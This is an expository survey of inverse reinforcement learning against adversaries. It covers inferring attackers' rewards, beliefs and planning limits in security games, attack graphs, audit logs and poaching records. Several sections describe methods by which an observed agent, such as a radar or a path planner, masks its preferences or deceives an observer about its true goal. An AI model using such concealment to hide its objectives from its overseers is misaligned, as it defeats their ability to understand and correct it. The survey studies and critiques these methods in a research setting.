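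Changing the yard can separate these explanations, whereas another thousand nights of recordings in the same yard would only measure the 80% more precisely. Suppose building work lengthens the dark route to seven steps, and the intruder now takes it half the time. Then $4\,\theta_{\text{step}} - \theta_{\text{lit}} = 0$, and only $\theta_{\text{step}} = -0.69$ and $\theta_{\text{lit}} = -2.77$ satisfy both equations. An observer who trusted the first answer would have expected the intruder to take the longer dark route 92% of the time.

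A defender can make such changes deliberately, for example by trying several patrol schedules to learn an attacker's payoffs. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (2025) treats the leader's moves as a way to reveal an adversary's intent.

The recovered reward can be useful even when it isn't unique. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) simulated 36 battles in which one side assaulted, flanked or fell back. They recovered a reward function from each battle and trained a classifier to identify the strategy from it. The classifier was right 72% of the time, compared with 61% for one that used a summary of the movements themselves, a difference of about four battles. Mistakes were common when the forces started close together, because many soldiers died before any strategy could take shape.

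Rucker and colleagues expected rewards to be the better guide because an aggressive commander stays aggressive on new terrain, even though the right movements there are different. They didn't test a counter-strategy. Their method inferred the rewards by replaying each battle with one soldier free to move while everyone else repeated their recorded movements, so the enemy never reacted to that soldier.

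### When the observed agent is an opponent

The taxi drivers would have taken the same routes if nobody had been recording them, but an attacker that knows the defender is learning from it can choose some movements to mislead the defender. An attacker's route also depends on where the defender has put its guards, so the same reward can produce different trajectories against different defences. The defender can't wait for a complete set of recordings either, because it gets each one only by being attacked.

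Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build all three difficulties into a zero-sum game. Its name contrasts it with cooperative IRL, in which a person helps a machine to learn what the person wants. At the start, chance draws an intent $\theta$ that only the attacker sees. At every stage both sides see the state and choose their actions at the same moment. The attacker's reward is $R(s,a,d,s';\theta)$, where $d$ is the defender's action and $s'$ the next state, and the defender loses the same amount. Neither side sees the rewards during play, so the defender can learn about the intent only from the attacker's actions. From state $s$ and belief $b$, the value of the game is

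$$v(s,b) = \max_{\sigma_A}\min_{\sigma_D}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,d_t,s_{t+1};\theta)\Big],$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_D$ are the two sides' strategies and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The defender can't apply Bayes' rule here because, unlike in the barrier game, the attacker hasn't committed to a strategy that the defender knows. Zhang and colleagues solve this problem with a second game, in which the attacker chooses its own intent and receives a bonus $\zeta(\theta)$ for choosing intent $\theta$. If the second game has value $w$, the defender's best strategy in it limits the payoff of an attacker with intent $\theta$ to $w - \zeta(\theta)$, whatever the attacker does. The defender therefore replaces its belief with a list of bonuses, one for each intent, and can update the list from the observed actions and states alone.

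The secret changes only the attacker's payoffs, so each stage reduces to a linear program with none of the barrier game's bilinear constraints. The algorithm solves these programs for a finite sample of beliefs and bonus lists, and interpolates between them.

### A thief with out-of-date records

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a thief who can visit a museum or a gallery on each of two nights. An unguarded museum is worth $\theta$ to the thief and an unguarded gallery $1-\theta$. A guard halves the value of either place. Old records show that $\theta$ was $1/3$, so the gallery was worth twice as much as the museum, but the thief's preference has since reversed to $\theta = 2/3$.

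A guard who relies on the records stands at the gallery both nights, and the thief takes 2/3 from the museum each night, for a total of 4/3. Suppose the guard instead tosses a coin on the first night to choose between the gallery and the museum. The thief goes to the museum and takes 1/2 on average. The guard infers that the thief prefers the museum and stands there on the second night, which limits the thief to 1/3 and gives the published total of 5/6.

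This total holds only if the thief is honest. If it goes to the gallery on the first night, it averages only 1/4 there. But the guard then draws the wrong conclusion and stands at the gallery on the second night, and the thief takes 2/3 from the museum. Its total is 11/12, which is more than it would get by being honest.

The guard can protect itself by relying a little less on what the thief does on the first night. Suppose that intents of 1/3 and 2/3 are equally likely. If the guard returns to the place the thief visited first with probability 7/8, the thief gets 7/8 in total whether it is honest or deceptive. No other strategy lets the guard guarantee a lower average for the thief. The thief's best strategy is then to also toss a coin to choose its first target, so the guard learns nothing from that choice.

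Watching still helps the guard. A guard who tossed a coin on both nights would concede a total of 1, which is 1/8 more than a guard who watches. The thief loses this 1/8 on average because, to hide its preference, it has to begin with the place it values less half the time.

### The attack-graph experiment

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues simulated intrusions on attack graphs. Each node is a condition the attacker may have achieved, such as control of a machine, and each connection is an exploit that leads from one condition to another. At each stage the attacker chose exploits to attempt and the defender chose exploits to block. An unblocked exploit succeeded 80% of the time. They used 20 random graphs of each size from 6 to 10 nodes. The attacker had ten possible intents, which determined how much it valued each node.

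The non-cooperative method was compared with multi-agent IRL, which recovers the rewards of several interacting agents from recordings of their equilibrium play. A defender using multi-agent IRL learned an intent from past attacks and then played the equilibrium strategy for that intent. Attackers earned less on average against the non-cooperative method at every graph size. The proposed explanation is that an attacker cannot deceive indefinitely, because it must eventually pursue its goal.

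However, the test gave the learn-first defender an intent that was generally wrong and no way to correct it. The result therefore shows the danger of acting on an out-of-date model, but not how much better the new method would do than a defender that learned from old attacks and kept updating, or one whose records were still accurate. The defender also had the complete list of possible intents.

### Learning while interacting

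Non-cooperative IRL applies only to zero-sum games. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows any relation between the two sides' rewards. Its method alternates between two levels of optimization.

1. The defender computes a strategy for both sides from its current reward estimates, plays its own part and records what the attacker does.
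2. At the lower level, it adjusts its estimate of the attacker's reward by a gradient search like the one in the yard, with a small penalty for large weights.
3. At the upper level, it adjusts the reward function that drives its own strategy, so as to increase the payoff it actually receives.

The third step is the hard one, because a change in the defender's strategy also changes the attacker's behaviour, and so the reward that the lower level infers. If $\theta_D$ and $\theta_A$ are the two sets of reward weights, $f$ the defender's expected loss and $L$ the lower level's error, the gradient that accounts for this is

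$$\nabla_{\theta_D} f - \nabla^2_{\theta_D\theta_A}L\,\big[\nabla^2_{\theta_A}L\big]^{-1}\nabla_{\theta_A} f.$$

The second term accounts for the effect that passes through the inferred reward. The method avoids computing the second derivatives directly by shifting all the weights at once by small random amounts, first in one direction and then in the opposite one, and comparing the results. The computation for each update then grows in proportion to the length of a trajectory rather than its square.

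Mao and colleagues prove that over $K$ updates the average squared size of this gradient shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many updates. A gradient near zero doesn't guarantee a strategy close to the best one. If the attacker's reward is a weighted sum of known features, the payoff of the learned imitation also approaches the real attacker's payoff, but at the slower rate of $K^{-1/4}$, so halving that gap takes 16 times as many updates.

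One of the four tests used an attack graph of eight machines and ten exploits. The table gives the defender's average payoff over ten runs.

| Method | What the defender has | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | both true reward functions | −16.96 |
| Multi-agent IRL | demonstrations based on both true reward functions | −17.08 |
| Two-level method | its own payoffs and the attacks it observes | −17.38 |
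| Passive IRL | demonstrations made before it adapts | −20.13 |
| Cooperative IRL | a false assumption that the attacker shares its goals | −21.68 |

The two-level method closed about 87% of the gap between passive IRL and full knowledge, though its payoffs varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 3.59).

The scoring has a more serious problem. The tests derived both players' final strategies from the learned rewards and used the true rewards only to score the outcome. The defender therefore faced the attacker it had inferred, and an error in the inference could make that attacker easier to beat. This may explain why passive IRL scored 13.09 in another test, where full knowledge, supposedly the upper limit, scored 5.03. The payoff of −17.38 shows that the learned game resembles the true one, but it doesn't measure how well the defender would do against the real attacker.

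Both methods need a full view of the game. According to *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), network defenders see only local observations and rarely have an opponent's trajectories. It instead learns a compact summary of the attacker's behaviour from the defender's own recent observations and actions. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) shows that attackers can also use IRL against a defender's learning system.

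### Inferring who attacked a machine-learning model

Some attacks leave altered data instead of a trajectory. An attacker might change a few fields in a loan application so that a program misjudges it. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe such an attacker by what it knows about the program, which changes it can make, and what it wants the program to do. Given all three, they can compute the attacker's best alteration. To infer the three, they search for the combination whose predicted alterations come closest to the observed ones.

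For linear models, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, they prove that the answer isn't unique. For any observed alteration and any fixed values of two of the three characteristics, some value of the third makes the alteration optimal. For example, an applicant who changes only the income field may believe that the program ignores everything else, or may be unable to forge the other documents.

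The simulations agreed with the theorem. Against linear models, the method reproduced the attacks almost perfectly, but its estimates of the attacker were often less accurate than its starting guess. More attacks don't help much here, because a linear model often has the same best alteration for every input. With a polynomial model, the best alteration changes with the input, so the attacks vary and provide more information. Against polynomial models on artificial data, Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's abilities and aims almost exactly, but its knowledge remained hard to infer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for recovering knowledge rose from about 0.47 with 100 attacks to about 0.5 with 5,000.

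They also used the inferred attackers to retrain the models to resist further attacks. On a set of handwritten digits, the estimate of what the attacker knew about a linear model was hardly better than the starting guess, yet retraining with it gave 95–97% of the improvement available from knowing the true attacker. When the attacker's aim was unknown instead, retraining gave 72% to 105% of that improvement. A control that had the same background information but no observed attacks reached 15–20%.

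However, there was little room for improvement. On the digits, even perfect knowledge of the attacker raised the probability assigned to the right answer by at most 0.065. The defender also knew the attacker's mathematical form in advance, and the modelled attacker always made the most effective alteration, regardless of what that alteration revealed.

A wrong model of the attacker was good enough because the new attacks resembled the old ones. In the yard example, the two sets of weights also gave the same predictions until the dark route became longer.

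### When a coarse map looks like a preference

Standard IRL assumes that the observer knows the true states, the relevant features and the dynamics (how each action changes the state), and that the agent sees the world in the same terms. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single description of an opponent's intent, such as its next action or a future state, works across all tasks. Its method lets the learner weight several descriptions according to which ones improve its results. An error about the attacker's model of the world is harder to notice than an error about its intent, because the wrong explanation can fit the observed behaviour perfectly.

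Return to the yard with its original routes. The intruder turns left for the short, lit route and right for the dark one. Both lead to a second junction, where the depot is to the right and a dead end to the left. Entering and leaving the dead end costs four steps. This intruder doesn't mind light at all and wants only to save steps. But its map puts the two junctions in one superstate, so under the same-action constraint it must turn right with the same probability $r$ at both. The average number of steps, leaving out the final walk to the depot, is

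$$3 + 2r + \frac{4(1-r)}{r}.$$

This is lowest at $r=1$, where it equals 5. The intruder turns right every time and takes the dark route every night.

An observer with a complete map sees an intruder walk two extra steps to avoid one lamp and make no mistakes anywhere else. Using IRL, the observer concludes that avoiding a lit cell is worth at least two steps to the intruder. Lengthening the dark route to seven steps settled the question before, but here it makes the inference worse. The intruder still turns right, since $r=1$ is still its best choice, and the observer now concludes that avoiding a lit cell is worth at least four steps.

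The defender might then put lamps around the depot, but the intruder would walk past them. Shutting the dark route would work better. If turning towards the shut gate also wastes four steps, the intruder's best choice is to turn right half the time, and it needs 11 steps on average. An intruder with a complete map and a real dislike of light would need three steps.

### Inferring beliefs and limits as well as rewards

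If the defender has a list of possible maps, it can treat the map as the attacker type and apply Bayes' rule, as in the barrier game. Other methods try to estimate the agent's picture of the world without such a list. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) deals with people who act sensibly given a mistaken belief about what their actions do. Standard IRL recovers the wrong rewards from their behaviour, but it recovers accurate ones once a separate algorithm has estimated the mistaken belief. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) aims to jointly estimate the agent's reward, the dynamics the agent believes in and the real dynamics.

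Both methods concern beliefs about what actions do. The intruder with the coarse map could have correct beliefs about this and still be unable to act differently at the two junctions. A defender would have to add the same-action constraint to the behavioural model and also infer the boundaries of the superstates.

A defender can also infer what an attacker believes about it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes *inverse filtering*, in which an adversary tracks a drone with noisy sensors and acts on its estimate of the drone's position. The drone's operator, who knows the true position, infers this estimate from the adversary's actions and can also work out how accurate the sensors are. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) extends the calculation to adversaries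 with non-linear tracking methods, and describes the problem as a generalisation of IRL because the defender actively probes its opponent.

A defender can also mistake an attacker's limited planning for a preference. Suppose an attacker takes a prize worth 1 and ignores another that is 20 steps further away. If its discount factor is 0.95, the distant prize must be worth less than 2.8 to it. If the factor is 0.90, the limit is 8.2. But an attacker that plans only ten steps ahead would ignore the distant prize whatever its value, and a defender who concluded that the prize was safe might leave it unguarded. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents that looked a fixed number of steps ahead, and it recovered the agents' rewards better than an older algorithm, but those agents looked almost as far ahead as they needed to.

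Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exactly how far behaviour may depart from each of three standard behavioural models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends the analysis to the size of the error, including when a parameter such as the discount factor above is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that IRL requires some behavioural model.

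No amount of behavioural data can, by itself, reveal an attacker's planner, the process that turns its reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so an observer who allows every planner can't rule out any reward. A perfectly rational planner with reward $R$, for example, behaves exactly like one that always makes the worst choice for the reward $-R$. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd combinations of planner and reward are about as simple as the true one.

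A defender can still make progress by assuming that only a few explanations are plausible and testing those that call for different defences. In the yard, the defender could move the lamp from the short route to the dark one. An intruder that avoids light would switch to the short route. An intruder with the coarse map would keep turning right, but one that had a complete map and wanted to hide that would do the same.

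## How an observed agent can hide from inverse learning

An intruder can hide its map by taking the route that another kind of intruder would take. If it also knows how the observer draws conclusions, it can work out how far to depart from its preferred route and how much worse off that will leave it. Engineers have studied this problem mainly for cognitive radars, which adjust their signals to suit whatever they are tracking. Here the radar is the agent that needs to hide, and the observer is a drone it is tracking. The drone can manoeuvre in different ways, record how the radar responds and infer the radar's objective, which would help the drone to jam it.

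### What two responses reveal

The drone can use a test that economists developed to study shoppers. Suppose a radar tracks two drones, A and B, and has a budget of 12 in each round for measuring their positions precisely. The more erratically a drone flies, the more of the budget each unit of precision uses. The drones swap manoeuvres between rounds, so the amounts of budget used per unit of precision swap too. The table shows how many units of precision two different radars choose for A and B.

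| | Prices (A, B) | First radar | Second radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | 1, 2 | 6, 3 | 2, 5 |
| **Round 2** | 2, 1 | 3, 6 | 5, 2 |

The second radar's choices are inconsistent. In round 1, its round 2 choice would have used only 9 of its budget of 12, so it must prefer (2, 5) to (5, 2). Its choice in round 2 implies the opposite. No utility function that always rises with precision can explain both choices. The first radar's choices are consistent, because in each round the other round's choice would have required 15, which is over the budget.

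The economist Sydney Afriat published the general test in 1967. Let $\alpha_k$ be the prices in round $k$ and $\beta_k$ the response. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* states the theorem, some utility function explains all the responses if and only if there are numbers $\phi_k$ and positive numbers $\lambda_k$ such that

$$\phi_s - \phi_k \le \lambda_k\,\alpha_k\cdot(\beta_s-\beta_k) \quad \text{for every pair of rounds } k, s.$$

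Here $\phi_k$ is the utility of the response in round $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the value of a little more budget in that round. For the first radar, the inequalities are $\phi_2-\phi_1 \le 3\lambda_1$ and $\phi_1-\phi_2 \le 3\lambda_2$, which have many solutions. For the second radar, the right-hand sides are $-3\lambda_1$ and $-3\lambda_2$. Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \le -3(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible.

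Every solution yields a utility function that fits the data:

$$U(\beta) = \min_k\,\{\phi_k + \lambda_k\,\alpha_k\cdot(\beta-\beta_k)\}.$$

With $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, the observer can set $\phi_1=\phi_2$ and conclude that the first radar's utility weights both drones equally, or set $\phi_1=\phi_2+2$ and conclude that it weights A more. The test therefore produces a set of possible utilities, which can still help predict the radar's choices. If each unit allocated to either drone later counts 4/3 against the radar's budget, the radar can allocate 9 units in total, and only a split that gives each drone between 3 and 6 is consistent with its earlier choices.

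### Responses that barely fit

If the radar chooses its best responses and its utility has diminishing returns, its true utility always satisfies the inequalities. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) have the radar choose slightly worse responses, so that its true utility only just satisfies them. They call this inverse-inverse reinforcement learning (inverse IRL) because it designs behaviour to defeat IRL.

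The feasibility margin measures how far the true utility is from failing the test. Suppose the first radar's utility is $\ln A + \ln B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the units it buys for each drone. Its honest responses are then those in the table. Both responses give the same utility, and $\lambda_k$ is 1/6 in each round, so each inequality holds with $3/6 = 0.5$ to spare, and the margin is 0.5.

Let $\beta_k^*$ be the honest responses and $M$ the margin. The radar solves

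$$\min_{\beta_1,\dots,\beta_K} \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[u(\beta_k^*)-u(\beta_k)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_k\cdot\beta_k \le 1, \quad M(\beta) \le (1-\eta)\,M(\beta^*),$$

with prices scaled so that the budget is 1. The radar chooses $\eta$, the degree of masking: 0 means honest responses and 1 removes the whole margin. The constraint on the margin is not convex, so a solver may find only a local optimum.

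The radar with two drones can reduce its margin to zero by buying 4 units for each drone in both rounds. It then tracks them as well as an honest radar with a budget about 6% smaller. But the observer's forecast hardly changes. At a price of 4/3 each, the masked responses again imply that each drone will get between 3 and 6 units. A small margin makes the true utility look doubtful, which matters to an observer who wants a single best estimate, but it doesn't necessarily make the radar's next move harder to predict.

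Pattanayak and his co-authors simulated radars that answered 50 random probes with four-part responses. In one task, the observer knew the radar's budget and tried to infer its utility. In another, it knew the utility and tried to infer the limit on the radar's beam intensity. In both tasks, the radar lost more performance as $\eta$ increased, but they describe the loss as small compared with the masking it achieved. They report that, for the same $\eta$, a radar with a quadratic utility had to deviate only about a tenth as much as one whose utility was a sum of square roots.

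That comparison is hard to interpret because the method assumes diminishing returns and a quadratic utility has increasing ones, so the true utility can fail the inequalities even when the radar is honest. The definition of the margin is also ambiguous. The printed formula requires every inequality to reach its limit, but the accompanying explanation requires only one. If one is enough, the radar can remove its margin by giving the same response to two of the 50 probes, which would hide very little.

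### Noise on either side

Measurement errors can make honest choices look contradictory, so an observer with noisy data needs a statistical version of the test. It rejects the idea that the radar is maximising a utility only if the data are further from passing than noise would usually explain. The radar then tries to make such a test reject its true utility:

$$\min_{\beta_1,\dots,\beta_K} \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[u(\beta_k^*)-u(\beta_k)\bigr] - w\,P(\text{reject } u).$$

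The weight $w$ sets how much the radar values concealment. In the simulations, both the probability of rejection and the radar's loss rose with $w$. At the extreme, the radar gives the same response to every probe, and that response has to fit the tightest of the 50 budgets. A rough calculation from the published settings suggests that the radar would then lose about 30% of the square-root utility. The observer's task was hard even without concealment, because the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.55, which is larger than most components of an honest response in the square-root case.

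The radar may have noisy data too. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who controls the radar's utility by creating interference and wants to infer its budget. The radar hides the budget by slightly overspending or underspending, but sees the effect of the interference only with random error. They limit the probability that the masking misses its target after $K$ probes:

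$$P_{\text{err}} \le \Phi\!\left(\frac{2L\Delta\kappa}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}}\right)^{K}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. $L$, $\Delta$ and $\kappa$ bound how much the utilities, their slopes and the slack in the inequalities can vary. If the fraction equals 1, the limit is 18% after 10 probes and practically zero after 100. If it equals 3, the limit is still 87% after 100 probes. With the other constants fixed, less noise makes the fraction larger, so the guarantee is almost useless when the radar's information is nearly perfect. In a simulation with 100 probes, the radar had to depart further from its true budget as $\eta$ rose.

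*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) repeats the optimisation for hiding a utility. It correctly sets full masking at $\eta=1$, whereas one passage of the 2022 radar paper reverses the scale.

### Hiding which goal is real

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the observer an easier problem than the revealed-preference test, which allows for every possible utility. The observer knows a short list of possible reward functions, such as one for each destination on a map, and has to work out from a single trajectory which one is real.

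Their model of the observer compares each action with the best one for each candidate. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ for reward $r_i$, the observer's belief is

$$P(r_i \mid \tau) \propto P(r_i)\,\exp\Bigl(\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\bigl[Q_i(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Every unit of avoidable cost on the way to a destination therefore divides its odds by about 2.7.

Liu and her co-authors propose two ways to exploit this. The *ambiguity* method considers only actions that make progress towards the real goal and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It ignores decoys once the next step would lead away from them, since trying to keep all of them plausible can make the agent zigzag. The *irrationality* method scores each action by combining its value for the real goal with a bonus for making the whole path look senseless for every goal.

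The methods were tested on 40 path-planning maps and 10 Pac-Man maps. The deception score is the probability the observer assigns to the most likely decoy minus the probability it assigns to the real goal, averaged along the path.

| Agent | Average deception score |
|---|---|
| **Honest** | −0.24 |
| **Ambiguity** | −0.16 |
| **Irrationality, weight 0.3** | −0.13 |
| **Irrationality, higher weight** | −0.009 |

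The paper gives the higher weight as 0.5 in the design but 0.6 in the results. All the scores are below zero, so even the most deceptive agent made the best decoy look only about as likely as the real goal. Its paths were sometimes more than four times as long as an honest agent's. The ambiguity method produced the shortest deceptive paths.

### Estimating what the attacker believes

A defender may care less about an attacker's lasting goals than about what it believes at this moment. If an anti-aircraft gun is tracking an aircraft, the pilot would like to know where the gunner thinks the aircraft is. Inverse filtering, the method that a tracked drone's operator can use against its tracker, relies on a chain of four quantities:

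$$x_k \;\rightarrow\; y_k \;\rightarrow\; \hat x_k = T(\hat x_{k-1}, y_k) \;\rightarrow\; a_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the defender's true position and $y_k$ is the attacker's reading of it, which the defender can't see. The attacker's tracking method $T$ combines this reading with the previous estimate to form a new estimate $\hat x_k$. The attacker then acts on the new estimate, and $a_k$ is the defender's imperfect observation of that action.

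Suppose the defender is at 100 metres and knows that the attacker's last estimate of that position was 90. The attacker moves its estimate halfway towards each new reading, and its readings have a standard error of 4 metres. Before seeing the attacker act, the defender can predict that the new estimate will be 95, give or take 2. It then measures the gun's aim at 98, also give or take 2. The prediction and the measurement are equally reliable, so the defender averages them and puts the attacker's estimate at 96.5.

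An attacker can't hide its estimate just by concealing its actions. If this gun were out of sight for a long time, the defender could still calculate the attacker's estimate with a standard error of 2.3 metres, because the defender knows its own path and how the attacker tracks it. Watching the gun only reduces the error to about 1.5 metres.

The averaging works because every relationship in the example is a straight line and the errors are normally distributed. Himali Singh's doctoral thesis, *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (submitted in 2025 and posted online in September 2026), develops approximations for other cases. An inverse extended Kalman filter replaces each curve with a straight line near the current estimate. An inverse particle filter keeps many guesses about the attacker's estimate and updates them as follows.

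1. For each guess, it draws a reading that the attacker's sensor might have produced at the defender's true position.
2. It runs the attacker's tracking method on the guess and the reading.
3. It gives more weight to results that better explain the action the defender saw.
4. It draws a new set of guesses in proportion to these weights.

Singh proves that, under certain conditions, the particle filter approaches the best possible inverse filter as the number of guesses grows. The errors of the inverse extended Kalman filter stay bounded if the attacker's own filter is stable and some further conditions hold.

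No method was best in every simulation. In a strongly nonlinear one-dimensional problem, averaged over 250 runs, an inverse *ensemble* filter was the most accurate against three of four attackers. This filter moves a set of guesses with Kalman-style corrections instead of reweighting them. It assumed that the attacker used an ensemble filter, which was true of one of the three; the other two used different kinds of particle filter. The inverse extended Kalman filter was the least accurate against the same three attackers.

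The ranking changed in a tracking problem where sensors measured only direction. There the inverse extended Kalman filter was the most accurate in every case and took about 0.013 seconds for 20 steps, compared with 0.047 seconds for a particle filter with 100 guesses. In a radio-decoding test, a filter that also accounted for curvature did no better than the extended Kalman filter. Combining several normal distributions helped, but Singh had to track 15 quantities instead of two.

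Most of these filters require the defender to know the attacker's sensor, its tracking method and how it turns estimates into actions. Singh also develops versions that learn parts of this. But all the methods assume that the attacker doesn't know the defender is watching and isn't trying to hide.

### Observers who expect to be misled

The masking methods make a similar assumption. Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the observer applies its test without suspecting that the radar has adjusted its responses. They leave a suspicious observer to future work, partly because the resulting game may not have a unique equilibrium in pure strategies. In the barrier game, by contrast, concealment improved the attacker's payoff even though the defender knew the attacker's whole strategy.

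In the two-drone example, a suspicious observer could undo the masking. Suppose the radar's utility is $2\ln A + \ln B$, so its honest responses are (8, 2) and (4, 4). It masks them by moving each one halfway towards (4, 4), which gives (6, 3) and (4, 4). An observer who knows this rule can recover the honest responses by doubling each masked response's distance from (4, 4). Without knowing how far the radar moves its responses, the observer can't be sure what the honest ones were.

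Giving the same response in both rounds is safer. Among such responses, (4, 4) is the best for every radar that values A between half and twice as much as B. An observer who knows the rule then learns only that the radar is somewhere in this range. A radar with stronger preferences loses more this way. One that values A twice as much as B loses the equivalent of a fifth of its budget in round 1 and nothing in round 2. Protection against a suspicious observer depends on whether radars with different utilities respond alike, which the feasibility margin doesn't measure.

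The ambiguity method has a similar weakness. An agent using it never takes an action that it judges to lead away from its real goal, so an observer who knows the method can rule out any destination the agent has moved away from.

Liu and colleagues also showed 69 online participants partial paths and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, the participants' guesses were close to random. They judged even honest paths less accurately than the algorithm did, and early on they tended to favour a wrong destination when the agent was heading straight for its real one. After three-quarters of the path, the deceptive agents still misled the participants but, on average, no longer misled the algorithm. On maps with three destinations, though, the ambiguity method gave no protection by that stage.

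Liu and her co-authors suggest that the warning may have made the participants distrust honest paths. But they warned every participant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of suspicion from the difficulty of judging the shortest route by eye. The participants were also paid a flat four dollars, so they had little to lose by guessing wrong.

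## What records of real attacks reveal

After a computer break-in, an investigator usually has only an audit log, which lists the programs that ran, the files they touched and the network connections they opened. Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn such logs into trajectories and apply IRL to them. Wildlife rangers record the GPS positions of the wire snares they find. Researchers have used these records to predict where poachers will strike and, less often, to decide where rangers should go.

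### From an audit log to a list of preferences

Shinde and Doshi first turn the log into a provenance graph, in which each point is a program, a file or a connection, and each time-stamped arrow shows information passing from one to another. They then extract the attacker's actions from the graph in four steps.

1. They trace the graph backward from a known malicious file to the connection through which the attack entered, then forward to everything that connection could have affected.
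2. They mark as untrusted any program that received data from the suspect connection, any file that such a program wrote, and any program that ran such a file. This helps to separate the attack from harmless activity.
3. They search the graph for small patterns that stand for actions in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. If an untrusted program creates a file, for example, the attacker has downloaded a tool.
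4. They list the matches in order, along with the attacker's situation at each point, such as its privileges and whether it has left evidence.

They assume that the attacker's reward is a weighted sum of six features, most of which depend on a single kind of action.

| Feature | What counts towards it |
|---|---|
| **Discoverability** | downloading a tool |
| **Attributability** | contacting the attacker's control servers |
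| **Sophistication** | breaking in with full privileges from the start |
| **Impact** | gaining higher privileges later |
| **Evasion** | deleting evidence |
| **Duration** | staying on the machine, for example to steal data |

Two IRL methods estimate the weights. One finds the most probable weights under Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood. The other doesn't need a model of what each action does, and finds the weights that best fit the trajectory.

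The data came from exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which testers attacked computers running experimental logging software. Four of the attacks were on a FreeBSD machine (CADETS) and two were on a Linux machine (THEIA). The graphs had between 824 and 196,502 points.

| Attack | Actions | Rank correlation between methods | Fit error, Bayesian method | Fit error, other method |
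|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CADETS-1** | 18 | 0.94 | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| **CADETS-2** | 7 | 0.82 | 3.74 | 6.21 |
| **CADETS-3** | 55 | 0.94 | 4.18 | 9.61 |
| **CADETS-4** | 17 | 0.77 | 1.20 | 3.10 |
| **THEIA-1** | 12 | 0.94 | 4.40 | 11.77 |
| **THEIA-2** | 11 | 0.94 | 3.53 | 10.71 |

With six features, a correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring features. But both methods used the same trajectories and the same six features, so any mistake in those would affect both, and their agreement is not evidence that either is accurate. The fit error uses the learned rewards to compare the value of the real trajectory with the value of trajectories simulated from the learned strategy. A low error therefore means the learned rewards reproduce the behaviour, but many wrong rewards could do the same.

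Shinde and Doshi also compare the results with a "ground truth", but they derived it from accounts of the same attacks. In five cases, the features that the Bayesian method ranked highest were exactly those in the ground truth. In the sixth, CADETS-1, the method also ranked evasion highly, which the ground truth left out even though the attacker had deleted a file. The close match is unsurprising, because simply listing the actions in each attack would have identified the same top features in all six cases.

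The weights are also hard to interpret as preferences, because they don't distinguish an attacker that likes a risk from one that accepts it to get what it needs. All six attackers appear to value being discoverable and attributable, presumably because they needed tools and a way to control them.

Shinde and Doshi's main practical suggestion is that the weights could help identify an attacker, because preferences change less than tools do. Their data give some reason to doubt this. The attackers in CADETS-2, CADETS-3 and CADETS-4 contacted two of the same control servers, which suggests that one team was behind all three. Yet evasion ranked among the top features in CADETS-3 and low in the other two. Shinde and Doshi did not test whether their method could recognise the same attacker twice, or test any defence based on the weights, and they leave predicting an attacker's next moves to future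 work. Even a successful prediction would have been about testers in an exercise, whose choices may have reflected their instructions.

### Snares that nobody finds

Poachers choose their own targets and have something to lose, but rangers seldom see them. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) reports that rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda recorded 89,491 observations between 2010 and 2016. Of these, 2,063 were of poaching, and only 111 of those were of poachers in person. The paper also cites an estimate that rangers remove about 10% of snares.

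A snare in the records is therefore good evidence of poaching, while the absence of one is weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a square kilometre contains snares, and that a patrol finds them 40% of the time if they are there. After two patrols that find nothing, the chance is still

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6^2}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.6^2} \approx 13\%.$$

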